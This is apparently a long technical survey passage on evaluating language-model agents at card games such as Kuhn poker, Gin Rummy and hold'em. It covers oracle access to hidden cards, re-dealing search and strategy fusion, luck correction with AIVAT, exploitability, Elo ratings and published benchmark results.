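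They also repeated the setup for 100 games with a concurrency setting of 32 instead of 4, to test whether running many games at once would cause failures. Again, no model calls failed, so they conclude that failures under heavy load don't explain their main results.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment didn't show technical faults being mistaken for strategy, because the extra load never produced those faults. It is still unknown how much a burst of failures would change the results. The side opposing the werewolves won 30% of the games under heavy load and 39% in the original set. That gap could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect.

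## What changes when the hidden cards are shown?

Showing a player the hidden cards on purpose is called *oracle access*. The same player faces the same opponent with and without oracle access, and the difference in results is what the player gained from seeing the cards.

A clear gain means that the cards are useful and the player can use them. If there is no gain, the cards may be worth little, or the player may not know what to do with them. In Kuhn poker, we can tell which by calculating how much knowing the hidden card is worth.

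### What a peek is worth in Kuhn poker

Suppose player 1 can see player 2's card. Player 2 doesn't know this and keeps to its equilibrium policy. These are player 1's average results in each deal, with the equilibrium policy that always checks first as the comparison:

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Without the peek | Best play with the peek | With the peek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | −1 | bet | 0 |
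| jack | king | −1 | check, then fold | −1 |
| queen | jack | +2/3 | check, then call | +4/3 |
| queen | king | −4/3 | check, then fold | −1 |
| king | jack | +4/3 | check, then call | +4/3 |
| king | queen | +1 | bet | +4/3 |

In the first row, player 2 folds the queen to a bet two times in three, so the bluff breaks even instead of losing 1. Over all six deals, the peek raises player 1's average from −1/18 to +1/3 of a unit per hand, a gain of 7/18, or about 0.39.

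An LM agent that gained nothing from seeing the card would be wasting useful information, and one that gained 0.2 would be getting about half of the available gain. That available gain applies only to this opponent. If player 2 knew about the peek, it could reduce the gain, for example by calling more often with the queen.

Nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for Gin Rummy, so researchers have to estimate it from games.

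### A search that re-deals the cards

Kelidari and colleagues tested oracle access against their rule-based expert. One of their players chooses moves with a re-dealing search, which works roughly like this:

1. Collect all the cards the player can't see.
2. Shuffle them, deal the opponent a possible hand, and use the rest as the stock.
3. Try a move and play the imagined game to its end. This is one *rollout*.
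4. Record how well the move did.
5. Repeat with a new deal each time, then play the move with the best record.

This approach is called determinization. *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) describes the common pattern as sampling one possible state and evaluating it with a method made for games where everything is visible. Determinization methods are fast and work well in bridge and the card game Skat.

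In Gin Rummy, the re-dealing search won 10% of games against the expert with 10 rollouts per move, 17% with 30, 21% with 60 and 26% with 120. The oracle version, which starts every rollout from the true state of the game instead of re-dealing, won 41% with 10 rollouts and 85% with 120.

Several things besides seeing the opponent's hand contribute to the gap of 59 percentage points at the largest budget.

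One possible reason for the gap is noise in the ordinary search's estimates. In the example hand from the earlier sections, the player has twelve legal actions after drawing the king of diamonds. If the search divided 120 rollouts evenly, each action would get ten, and a win rate estimated from ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The oracle version's estimates are less noisy because all its rollouts start from the same cards. The ordinary search was still improving at 120 rollouts, so more rollouts might have narrowed the gap.

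The oracle search may also have had access to more than the opponent's hand. The true state includes the order of the stock, so a search that starts from it can reveal which cards are coming. In the example, the seven of spades would extend the player's run. Knowing that it was two cards down in the stock would be a big advantage that seeing the opponent's hand doesn't give.

Finally, the ordinary search deals the unseen cards uniformly, so it ignores the evidence in the opponent's moves. In the example, the opponent took the eight of clubs for a meld, which would make no sense with most of the hands the search deals. The likely hidden cards depend on what happened earlier in the game, a difficulty that *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) calls *non-locality*.

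### Strategy fusion

Re-dealing can also make a move look better than it is. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen, and the dealer offers to cancel the hand and return both players' stakes. Cancelling is worth 0. To estimate the value of playing on, a simple re-dealing search looks at the two possible deals, with player 2 again using its equilibrium policy:

- If player 2 holds the jack, player 1 should check and call a bet, which wins 4/3 on average.
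- If player 2 holds the king, player 1 should check and fold to a bet, which loses 1.

The average is +1/6, so the search rejects the offer to cancel the hand. But a real player facing a bet can't see whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, so they can't call against one and fold against the other. Playing on is therefore worth −1/3 at best, and player 1 should cancel the hand.

This mistake is *strategy fusion*. The search combines a good plan for one deal with a good plan for another into a strategy that no player could follow. The error occurs at the later decision, whether to call, but it also makes the earlier decision worse. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) describes the same effect, in which errors from later positions distort the estimated value of earlier moves. The method in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with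 Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays treating the cards as visible, and it helped most in games where strategy fusion has a large effect.

Kelidari and colleagues used information set Monte Carlo tree search, which other researchers developed to address this problem. It pools the results from all deals that look the same to the player. If player 1 held the queen in Kuhn poker, the search would keep one record for calling and one for folding, whichever card player 2 held. It is hard to say how much this helped in Gin Rummy, because 120 rollouts can build up useful records for only the next few moves.

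### A better comparison

Noise, uniform dealing and any remaining strategy fusion all lower the ordinary search's score, and a better search could reduce them without seeing the hidden cards. Kelidari and colleagues therefore say that the gap gives only a bound on the value of the information. An earlier version of their paper called the gap direct evidence that missing information was holding back their trained agents.

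The ordinary search is also a weak baseline. With 60 rollouts, it lost about two-thirds of its games against the trained agents, and the best of those agents won 34% of its games against the expert. The expert looks only at its own hand and the top discard, and as Kelidari and colleagues point out, it would win about half its games against a copy of itself. A player can therefore reach 50% against the expert without seeing any hidden cards. The oracle search gains 35 points over that player, compared with 59 over the ordinary search. A stronger player without the hidden cards would reduce the gap further.

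### A network that gained nothing

Kelidari and colleagues also trained a neural network with the opponent's real hand as part of its input. It won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% without the hand.

This doesn't contradict the search result. The oracle search can play out the consequences of each move from the true cards, while the network has to learn from wins and losses what an extra row of ones and zeros means. The network also wasn't given the order of the stock. Kelidari and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the network used the extra row at all.

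The comparison could also have missed a small benefit. Most of their broad comparisons used 400 to 600 games. If each of these two figures came from 600 games, the result would still be consistent with a true gain of about 4 percentage points, and differences between training runs would add more uncertainty.

I think the expert's score is the most useful clue here. The expert's rules use only part of the network's usual input, so the network could in principle have doubled its win rate with no extra information. It had not learned to make good use of the cards already in its input, and there was little reason to expect that adding ten more would fix that.

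### Did the scoring punish undercuts?

Kelidari and colleagues count any positive game score as a win, and PettingZoo's payoff code always gives a knock a positive score. Unless their evaluation replaced that code, a player who knocked and was undercut apparently still got a win.

This matters because avoiding an undercut is one of the best uses of knowing the opponent's hand. In the example, the player would lose 15 points by knocking under ordinary scoring. If the player waits, the opponent will probably knock on the next turn and win about 5. A player who could see the opponent's hand would therefore wait, and lose about 10 fewer points.

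If only the win count matters, the player should knock immediately, because knocking is a certain win and waiting probably leads to a loss. Knocking is the right choice whatever the opponent holds, so seeing the opponent's hand doesn't improve this decision.

Seeing the expert's hand could still help a player choose discards, because the player could work out exactly which ones the expert would take. But that calculation is complicated for a network to discover in training. The network's result is weak evidence about ordinary Gin Rummy, where the opponent's deadwood affects every decision to knock.

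### Hidden cards in recorded games

Seeing the hidden cards can also help a model learn how a game works before play begins. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each game as a program and varied what it saw in the records of five example games. In the *open deck* condition, the records included the hidden cards and every player's actions. In the *closed deck* condition, they included only what one player had seen and done. The hidden cards stayed hidden during the matches in both conditions.

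Each program has to determine which moves are legal, what they do and how the game is scored. Gemini also wrote an inference function, which takes a player's observations and actions and produces a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The agent used these histories as the imagined deals in its search, which ran 1,000 simulations per move.

Open-deck records make the program much easier to correct. The researchers could compare every state it predicted with the true one and send any mistakes back to Gemini. With closed-deck records, they could only check whether running the invented history through the program reproduced what the player had seen, which can happen even when the hidden cards are wrong.

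These are the results on new games:

| Game and records | Correct effects of moves | Invented histories that fit the observations | Average calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, open deck | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Leduc poker, closed deck | not reported | 97.1% | 9 |
| Gin Rummy, open deck | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |
| Gin Rummy, closed deck | not reported | 9.5% | 500 |

Gemini never finished a fully correct Gin Rummy program within the 500-call limit in either condition. (Lehrach and colleagues give 79% instead of 74.6% in their discussion of the results.) In Leduc poker, a far simpler game, hiding the cards in the records hardly mattered.

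Part of the difficulty in Gin Rummy came from reconstructing the whole history. With open-deck records, 95.1% of the inference function's answers fitted the observations when it had to produce only the current hidden state. This test is easier because the function can put a card in the opponent's hand on one turn and in the stock on the next without failing.

### What happened in the matches

In Leduc poker, there was little sign that closed-deck records led to worse play. Against Gemini choosing its own moves, the open-deck agent lost an average of 0.03 chips per game in one seat and won 1.55 in the other. The closed-deck agent won 0.57 and 0.49 in the same seats. Each figure comes from 100 games, and the results varied a lot from game to game.

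In Gin Rummy, the agents often forfeited by crashing or by trying an illegal move. The table shows how often the agent with the Gemini-written program did so:

| Opponent | Open deck, moving first / second | Closed deck, moving first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 4% / 13% | 97% / 99% |
| Search using the real game code | 94% / 94% | 93% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% / 0% | 38% / 76% |

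Open-deck records helped most clearly in games against random opponents, where they cut forfeits from nearly every game to fewer than one in seven. The open-deck agent still didn't play well. Its average losses in these matches, 4.92 and 15.99 points, are exactly what the 123-point forfeit penalty would produce alone, so the games it completed must have averaged zero, perhaps because most of them ended with nobody knocking.

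Gemini forfeited 199 of its 200 games against the open-deck agent, but only 86 of 200 against the closed-deck agent. The closed-deck agent forfeited the other 114, often before Gemini could make a mistake, so Gemini may not have become better at following the rules.

Lehrach and colleagues' closed-deck agent lost an average of about 17 points to Gemini in Gin Rummy across both seats, although they say that it still beats or matches Gemini. It won an average of 29.52 points when it moved first and lost an average of 63.96 when it moved second. Every one of these games ended in a forfeit, so the results don't show which side plays Gin Rummy better.

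The open-deck result is about learning the rules from examples. It doesn't show how much an agent would gain from seeing its opponent's hand during a game.

### An oracle test for language models

No published experiment seems to have given an LM agent its opponent's real cards and measured how much its play improves. The closest is in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), who tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of games, including a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting.

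Researchers trained simple statistical models to estimate the hidden information from each language model's internal activity, then put those estimates in the language model's prompt. Adding the estimates didn't consistently improve payoffs, although the best possible moves based on them would have done so in about 95% of games. The estimates were useful, but the language models often failed to use them to choose better moves.

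This suggests that an LM agent might gain little from seeing the real cards even when they are valuable, though it isn't a true oracle test because an estimate can be wrong. The models are also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

A proper test would use the same deals, seats and opponent whether the cards are hidden or shown, and score undercuts by the ordinary rules. It should also report forfeits separately. If Gemini had seen its opponent's cards in the Gin Rummy matches, it could have understood them perfectly and still lost nearly every game for trying illegal moves.

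Adding ten cards makes the prompt longer, which might affect play whatever the cards are. An evaluator could check this with a third condition that adds ten cards from an old, unrelated hand, clearly labelled as such. The oracle prompt should also state that the player is allowed to use the opponent's cards. Otherwise, a model might treat using them as cheating and ignore them.

If the agent doesn't improve, it may not have understood the extra information. The evaluator can check by asking it which cards the opponent holds. Kingston and colleagues ask about beliefs in a separate call after the agent has chosen its action, so the question can't influence that move. The same approach would work here.

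The evaluator also needs a player that is known to use hidden cards well. One of Kingston and colleagues' scripted opponents calculates how likely each hidden state is and chooses a best response. If this player were given the true state instead of having to estimate it, its improvement would show how much there was to gain. In Kuhn poker against an equilibrium opponent, it should gain the full 0.39 units when playing from the first seat. An LM agent that gained nothing in the same setup would be failing to use the card.

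For Gin Rummy, revealing the hidden information in stages would help. An agent could first see only the opponent's deadwood total, which is most useful for deciding when to knock, then the full hand, which also helps with discards, and finally the order of the stock. Kelidari and colleagues' oracle search may have combined all three, so we can't tell from its 85% which one mattered most.

An evaluator would need about 1,250 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 25% to 30%, although using the same deals in both conditions could reduce that number. In Kuhn poker, about 200 hands per condition would be enough to detect the full gain of 0.39 units.

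## How is play scored, and how well do current models play?

The simplest score is the share of games an agent wins. In card games, that share depends on luck, the agent's seat and the opponent's strength as well as the agent's skill.

Luck can make a losing player look like a winner. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a far stronger poker program. Over 5,000 hands, GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Subtracting an estimate of its luck changed that result to a loss of 18 big blinds per 100 hands.

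A player's seat also affects the score. Player 1 in Kuhn poker loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, even with perfect play. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) proved that the dealer has a significant advantage in two-player limit hold'em, a much larger game.

Weak opponents hide differences between players. Kelidari and colleagues' trained Gin Rummy agents and their rule-based expert each won over 99% of their games against random opponents, but the expert won about two-thirds or more of its games against the trained agents. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands against five other language models. Strong professionals win about 5 against their usual opponents, so GPT-5.2's win rate is probably due more to the other models' weakness than to its own skill.

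Win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A poker player who wins three small pots and loses one large one has won 75% of the hands and may still have lost money, so poker evaluators usually count chips.

### How many games are enough?

If an agent wins a share *p* of *n* independent games, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an agent that wins about half its games, this gives:

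| Games | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 percentage points |
| 80 | ±11.0 |
| 600 | ±4.0 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin of error on a win rate takes four times as many games. Comparing two agents takes even more games, because both win rates are uncertain. If each agent plays 50 games against the same opponent, their win rates have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

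One of Kelidari and colleagues' language models beat a trained agent three games to two. A 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so the match gives almost no evidence of which player was better.

Large samples take a long time to collect with language models. At the 9 to 27 seconds per move that Kelidari and colleagues measured, 2,000 games with 20 decisions each would take 100 to 300 hours if played one after another. Evaluators therefore look for ways to get more information from each game.

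### Playing each deal twice

One way to cancel the advantage of better cards or a better seat is to play every deal twice, with the agents swapping seats for the second game. Agent A's result in the first game is *s* + *d* + *e*, where *s* is its advantage in skill, *d* is the advantage of its cards and seat, and *e* is all other luck. In the second game, agent B has A's original cards and seat, so A's result is *s* − *d* + *e*′, where *e*′ is the other luck in that game. The average of the two results is *s* + (*e* + *e*′)/2.

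If both agents in Kuhn poker play the equilibrium in which player 1 always checks first, agent A's average over two hands has a variance of 0.69 when each hand uses a new deal and 0.11 when both hands use the same deal. With repeated deals, the evaluator needs only about a sixth as many hands for the same precision.

The saving is probably smaller in Gin Rummy, because the two games soon diverge. If one agent draws from the stock where the other takes the discard, every later stock card may go to a different player. Poker games also diverge when models bet differently. In one example from Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), several models played a pair of aces from the same shuffle, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467.

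GameLab replays Gin Rummy deals with the same hands and stock but swaps the players. Softmax does the same in a poker test for AI policies, moving the players halfway around the table for the second hand.

The two games of a pair aren't independent, so an evaluator should calculate the margin of error from the results of whole pairs. GameLab's plan suggests a standard interval for win rates, which treats every game as independent. With swapped deals, that interval would usually be too wide, so the evaluator would lose some of the benefit of swapping.

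### A fixed opponent for Gin Rummy

Ranking agents by their games against each other gives a scale that shifts whenever the agents change. Kelidari and colleagues instead measured every agent against the same rule-based expert, which never learns. The expert checks every valid arrangement of its cards, so it always finds the melds that leave the least deadwood. It then follows three rules:

1. Take the top discard only if that lowers the best achievable deadwood. Otherwise draw from the stock.
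2. Discard the card that leaves the least deadwood, choosing the highest card if there is a tie.
3. Knock as soon as possible, and go gin only if that causes no delay.

In the earlier example hand, the expert would leave the jack of hearts, draw the king of diamonds, discard it and knock with 9 points of deadwood. It would actually have knocked a turn earlier, since its other ten cards already had only 9 points of deadwood. The expert doesn't take into account that the opponent picked up the eight of clubs, because it has no model of the opponent's hand.

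The best agent that Kelidari and colleagues trained combined all the training methods that had helped, and it won 34.2% (±2.1 points) of 2,000 games against the expert. The expert therefore won at most about 66% of those games, so the 70% to 99% range that the researchers report for all their agents leaves this one out. The 34.2% is probably slightly too high, because they used results against the expert to choose which version of the agent to keep.

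When the researchers replaced the expert's third rule with one that made it hold out for gin, its win rate against an earlier trained agent fell from 70% to 15%, yet it went gin in 96% of its games against random opponents. Random opponents are slow to knock, which gives the expert time to wait for gin, but a competent opponent ends the hand first. As noted earlier, the payoffs may exaggerate the benefit of knocking early.

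The expert plays 600 games in about two minutes, and anyone can use it to test later agents on the same scale. But it is predictable, so an agent that learned exactly which discards the expert takes could win more often without getting better at Gin Rummy against anyone else. No one seems to have published a test of a language model against it yet.

### Subtracting the luck

When the deck and the opponent's policy are known, an evaluator can estimate how lucky each hand was and subtract that estimate from the result. GTO Wizard does this with the method from *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018).

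A simplified version for Kuhn poker corrects only for the deal. Player 1 averages −1/18 over all deals at equilibrium, but +1 with the king against the queen and −1 with the jack against the king. The correction is the average before the deal minus the average after it:

| What happens | Actual result | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King against queen, both check | +1 | −19/18 | −1/18 |
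| Jack against king, player 1 folds to a bet | −1 | +17/18 | −1/18 |
| Jack against king, player 1 calls a bet | −2 | +17/18 | −19/18 |

In the first two rows, player 1 plays correctly and gets the same adjusted result whether the cards are good or bad. In the last row, player 1 calls with the lowest card, a mistake that costs one unit, and the adjusted result is exactly one unit lower.

The corrections average zero over the six deals, even if the estimated values are wrong, so they don't favour either player in the long run. If the evaluator wrongly used +5 instead of +1 for king against queen, the average before the deal would rise by 2/3. The correction for that deal would fall by 10/3 and the other five would each rise by 2/3, so the six would still add up to zero. Poor estimates leave more noise in the results but don't bias them, and an agent can't raise its expected score by playing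 to suit the estimates.

AIVAT makes similar corrections for a player's random choices when their probabilities are known. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and checks, and player 2 holds the jack. Player 1's average is then 2/3. It rises to 1 if player 2 checks and falls to 0 if player 2 bluffs, so AIVAT subtracts 1/3 after a check and adds 2/3 after a bluff. Since player 2 bluffs one time in three, these corrections also average zero.

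Finally, AIVAT considers every hand that the known player could have held, weighted by how likely that player was to act the same way with each one. The steps for GPT-5.4 in the GTO Wizard test, in big blinds per 100 hands, were:

- actual winnings: +29.05
- average over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held: +5.52
- minus 9.59 for lucky cards: −4.07
- minus 13.77 for lucky choices by GTO Wizard AI: −17.84

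Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips but had a negative adjusted score. Ranked by actual winnings, these two models would have placed first and second, and both would have appeared to beat GTO Wizard AI.

Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation of a match between people and a poker program by 85%, so 44 times fewer hands give the same precision. Provost and colleagues report that about ten times fewer hands are needed.

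The full method needs one player's exact probabilities, which are rarely available when two language models play each other, but the corrections for the cards still work without them. For Gin Rummy, an evaluator could use the rule-based expert as the known player and estimate the value of a deal from the two hands' starting deadwood. The estimate would be crude, but it wouldn't bias the score.

### Exploitability and distance from equilibrium

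A good result against an equilibrium opponent doesn't mean that an agent is hard to beat. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker never bluffs with the jack but otherwise plays the equilibrium policy. Player 1 still averages −1/18 when using an equilibrium policy.

A player 1 who knows about the habit can do better by folding the queen to every bet and always opening with a bet on the king. Player 1's average then rises to +1/18. The exploitability of player 2's policy is the difference between this average and the game's equilibrium value, which is 1/9 of a unit per hand.

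Provost and colleagues separate mistakes that lose to a perfect opponent from mistakes in how often a player chooses each good action. Their benchmark measures only the first kind, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. They found an example of the second kind in GPT-5.3, which reraised before the shared cards only with its very best hands. An attentive opponent could fold whenever it reraised. The models may therefore be easier to beat than their scores suggest.

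To calculate exploitability, an evaluator needs the agent's probability for each action at every information set. In Kuhn poker, each seat has only six possible prompts, so an evaluator can estimate these probabilities by giving the agent each prompt many times and counting its replies. The best-response calculation exploits random errors in those counts as well as the agent's actual tendencies, so a small sample tends to make the agent look more exploitable than it is.

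A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can't play the second seat perfectly, because the only equilibrium policy for that seat requires bluffing with the jack one time in three.

Distance from a computed equilibrium is easier to calculate. Kingston and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

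If a model always bluffs with the jack when the equilibrium policy is to bluff a third of the time, the distance between the two policies is ½(2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3. The equilibrium policies are very accurate, with exploitability of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in each game.

The distance doesn't measure how much a mistake loses. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack and folding the king to a bet are both at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium. But the call loses 2 chips instead of 1, while the fold loses 1 chip instead of winning 2. An agent can also be far from one equilibrium because it is playing another, as the first section explained.

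Neither score is available for full Gin Rummy, because its roughly 10^52 information sets are far too many to search for a best response or an equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues essentially solved limit hold'em, but that game has only about 10^14.

An evaluator could train a player to beat one particular Gin Rummy agent. If scoring is zero-sum and the two alternate seats, the player's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the player doesn't win, the agent might be strong or the training might have been poor.

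### Ratings, and what they hide

When many agents play each other, evaluators often summarise the results with one rating per agent. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, the ratings *R* predict how often one player beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of games, and a lead of 400 to about 91%. In a *round robin*, every agent plays every other, so no agent gets a better rating just from facing weaker opponents. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes over a hundred matches between each pair of models for the chess ranking in its Game Arena. The televised knockout matches don't determine that ranking.

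A single rating can't describe a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. All three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts that every match is even.

The ranking can then depend on who else takes part. If two copies of C join the round robin, these are the average win rates:

| Agent | Three agents | With two more copies of C |
|---|---|---|
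| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B now looks best and A worst, though their play hasn't changed. This could easily happen in a test that includes several versions of the same model. The simplest remedy is to publish the win rate for every pair along with the ratings.

Another way to score play is to treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game and rate each model against an equilibrium mixture of the others. Such methods can be designed so that adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings. Kaggle's Game Arena uses a game-theoretic evaluation for Werewolf, which its leaderboard calls an equilibrium rating.

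### Poker against a stronger program

The GTO Wizard Benchmark gives the clearest measure of how well language models play poker, because every model faces the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI, and the scores are adjusted for luck. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

Provost and colleagues published these results in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The margins below are 1.96 times the standard errors in their detailed results, because their summary table mixes standard errors with 95% margins.

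| Player | Adjusted result per 100 hands | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| Always folds or checks | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | ±29.6 |

The top three are too close to rank. They all did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro by a clear or nearly clear margin, and far better than GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. Grok 4 did about as well as a player that folds whenever it faces a bet.

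Provost and colleagues emphasise how far the models remain below GTO Wizard AI. The best models, given only a prompt, lost to it at about the same rate as Slumbot, a program built only for poker. They might still not draw a match with Slumbot, since two players can lose equally to a third for different reasons.

Some losses come from misreading cards, though the agent's reasoning may otherwise be sound. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched.

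The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to run. Halving the margin of error would have raised the total cost to about $7,700.

In May 2026, Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, published results for newer models against the same opponent. They also tested the models with rules written by experienced poker players. A program classifies the current situation, adds only the relevant rules to the prompt and limits the model to reasonable actions. These are the results per 100 hands, with error terms that appear to be single standard errors:

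| Model | Ordinary prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |

The rules roughly halved the losses, although the improvement for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. They also supply much of the strategy, so the right-hand column measures a model combined with expert advice. The ordinary prompt better measures what a model can do alone, and with that prompt GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3 is within the margin of error.

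GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* states that no major language model has beaten its agent. The published scores above are all for models older than GPT-6, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### Models against each other

Kaggle's Game Arena runs much larger tests. *Game Arena* (2026), published in September, covers chess, two-player poker and eight-player Werewolf. The poker benchmark used 900,000 hands and methods to reduce the effect of luck, and scored models in big blinds per 100 hands. If ten models shared those hands equally, each pair would play 20,000 hands, four times as many as each model played against GTO Wizard AI.

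*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf in January 2026. A Werewolf rating is harder to interpret than a poker score because a model's results also depend on its role and its teammates. The rating also combines skill at deceiving others as a werewolf with skill at detecting deception as a villager.

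Vals AI's results, last updated on 23 December 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Seventeen models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at tables of ten, in games of 100 hands. To control for luck, Vals AI first had ten models play each of ten shuffles in ten seating arrangements. It rated the models with TrueSkill, a system designed for games with many players, which estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is.

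GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,090.3. If those figures are the estimated skills, TrueSkill's standard settings predict that GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek only about 57% of the time. The ratings depend on finishing order, and players who ran out of chips were eliminated from the game, so the ratings reward survival as well as winnings.

*Poker Arena* (2026) gave seven models nine scores instead of one, based on 50 tournaments with 1,000 hands. Four models led on at least one score, but this doesn't show that each has its own strengths. If all seven were equally good and the nine scores were independent, chance alone would produce about five different leaders.

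The newest ratings come from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a November evaluation of language-model agents in games. They include several models released in the autumn:

| Model | Elo | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 | 509 to 580 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 515 | 481 to 552 |
| GPT-5.5 | 458 | 428 to 487 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 311 | 280 to 342 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 282 | 254 to 305 |
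| GPT-6 Astra | 241 | 212 to 264 |

The top two models are too close to rank, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 corresponds to winning about 82% of games. Newer models don't always rank higher. For example, GPT-5.5 has a large lead over GPT-6 Astra.

The amount of reasoning may explain part of this. Gemini 3.8 Flash used about seven times as many tokens as Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-5.5 used nearly three times as many as GPT-6 Astra. But it can't explain everything, because Grok 4.7 used almost as many tokens as Gemini 3.8 Flash and was rated only 224. These ratings compare the models with each other and don't measure how close any of them is to perfect play.

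### Gin Rummy

For Gin Rummy, the main public ranking of language models is GameLab's *AI Model Leaderboard*. It covers models from late 2025 and early 2026, and no newer table seems to exist. An episode continues until one player reaches 100 points. GameLab gives no margins of error, so the intervals below are calculations from the numbers of wins:

| Model | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
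| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 of 80 | 86.3% | 77% to 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 of 80 | 68.8% | 58% to 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 of 80 | 60.0% | 49% to 70% |

Claude's lead is probably real, but the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

All three models in the table won more than half their games, so they must have played weaker opponents too. GameLab's experiment also included DeepSeek V3.2 and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1. If the five models played only each other, with 20 episodes for each pair, there were 200 episodes, and the three models in the table won 172 of them. They would have won 60 of those in games among themselves and the other 112 in 120 episodes against DeepSeek and Grok.

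That means each of the three won at least 32 of its 40 episodes against the two weaker models. GPT-5.2 would have won between 8 and 16 of its 40 episodes (20% to 40%) against Claude and Gemini, despite its overall win rate of 60%.

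## Does the agent's picture of the hidden cards match the evidence, and does it act on it?

An agent can lose at cards because it misjudges the opponent's hand, or because it judges the hand well but chooses a poor action. A win rate can't separate these failures, so an evaluator needs to know what the agent believes about the hidden cards, what the evidence supports, and which action is best given that belief. In Kuhn poker, we can work all of this out by hand.

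### One bet in Kuhn poker

Suppose you hold the queen and check, and the opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the opponent always bets a king and bets a jack one time in three, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(king | bet) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

An agent that still says 1/2 after the bet has ignored this evidence. Its total variation distance from the correct belief is ½(|1/2 − 3/4| + |1/2 − 1/4|) = 0.25. This distance is the amount of probability the agent would have to move from one card to the other to match the correct belief.

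With the payoffs from the first section, these are the values of calling and folding for different beliefs:

| Believed chance of a king | Distance from 3/4 | Value of calling | Value of folding | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | call |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.8 | −1 | call |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1 | −1 | either |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.2 | −1 | fold |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | −2 | −1 | fold |

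Calling and folding are equally good at a belief of 3/4, but only calling is a best response at 1/2. An agent that reports 1/2 and then folds has the wrong belief and contradicts it, yet it loses nothing by folding against an equilibrium opponent. An agent that reports 0.70 and folds also contradicts its belief, but by its own estimate it loses only 0.2 of a unit.

### Asking for a belief at every decision

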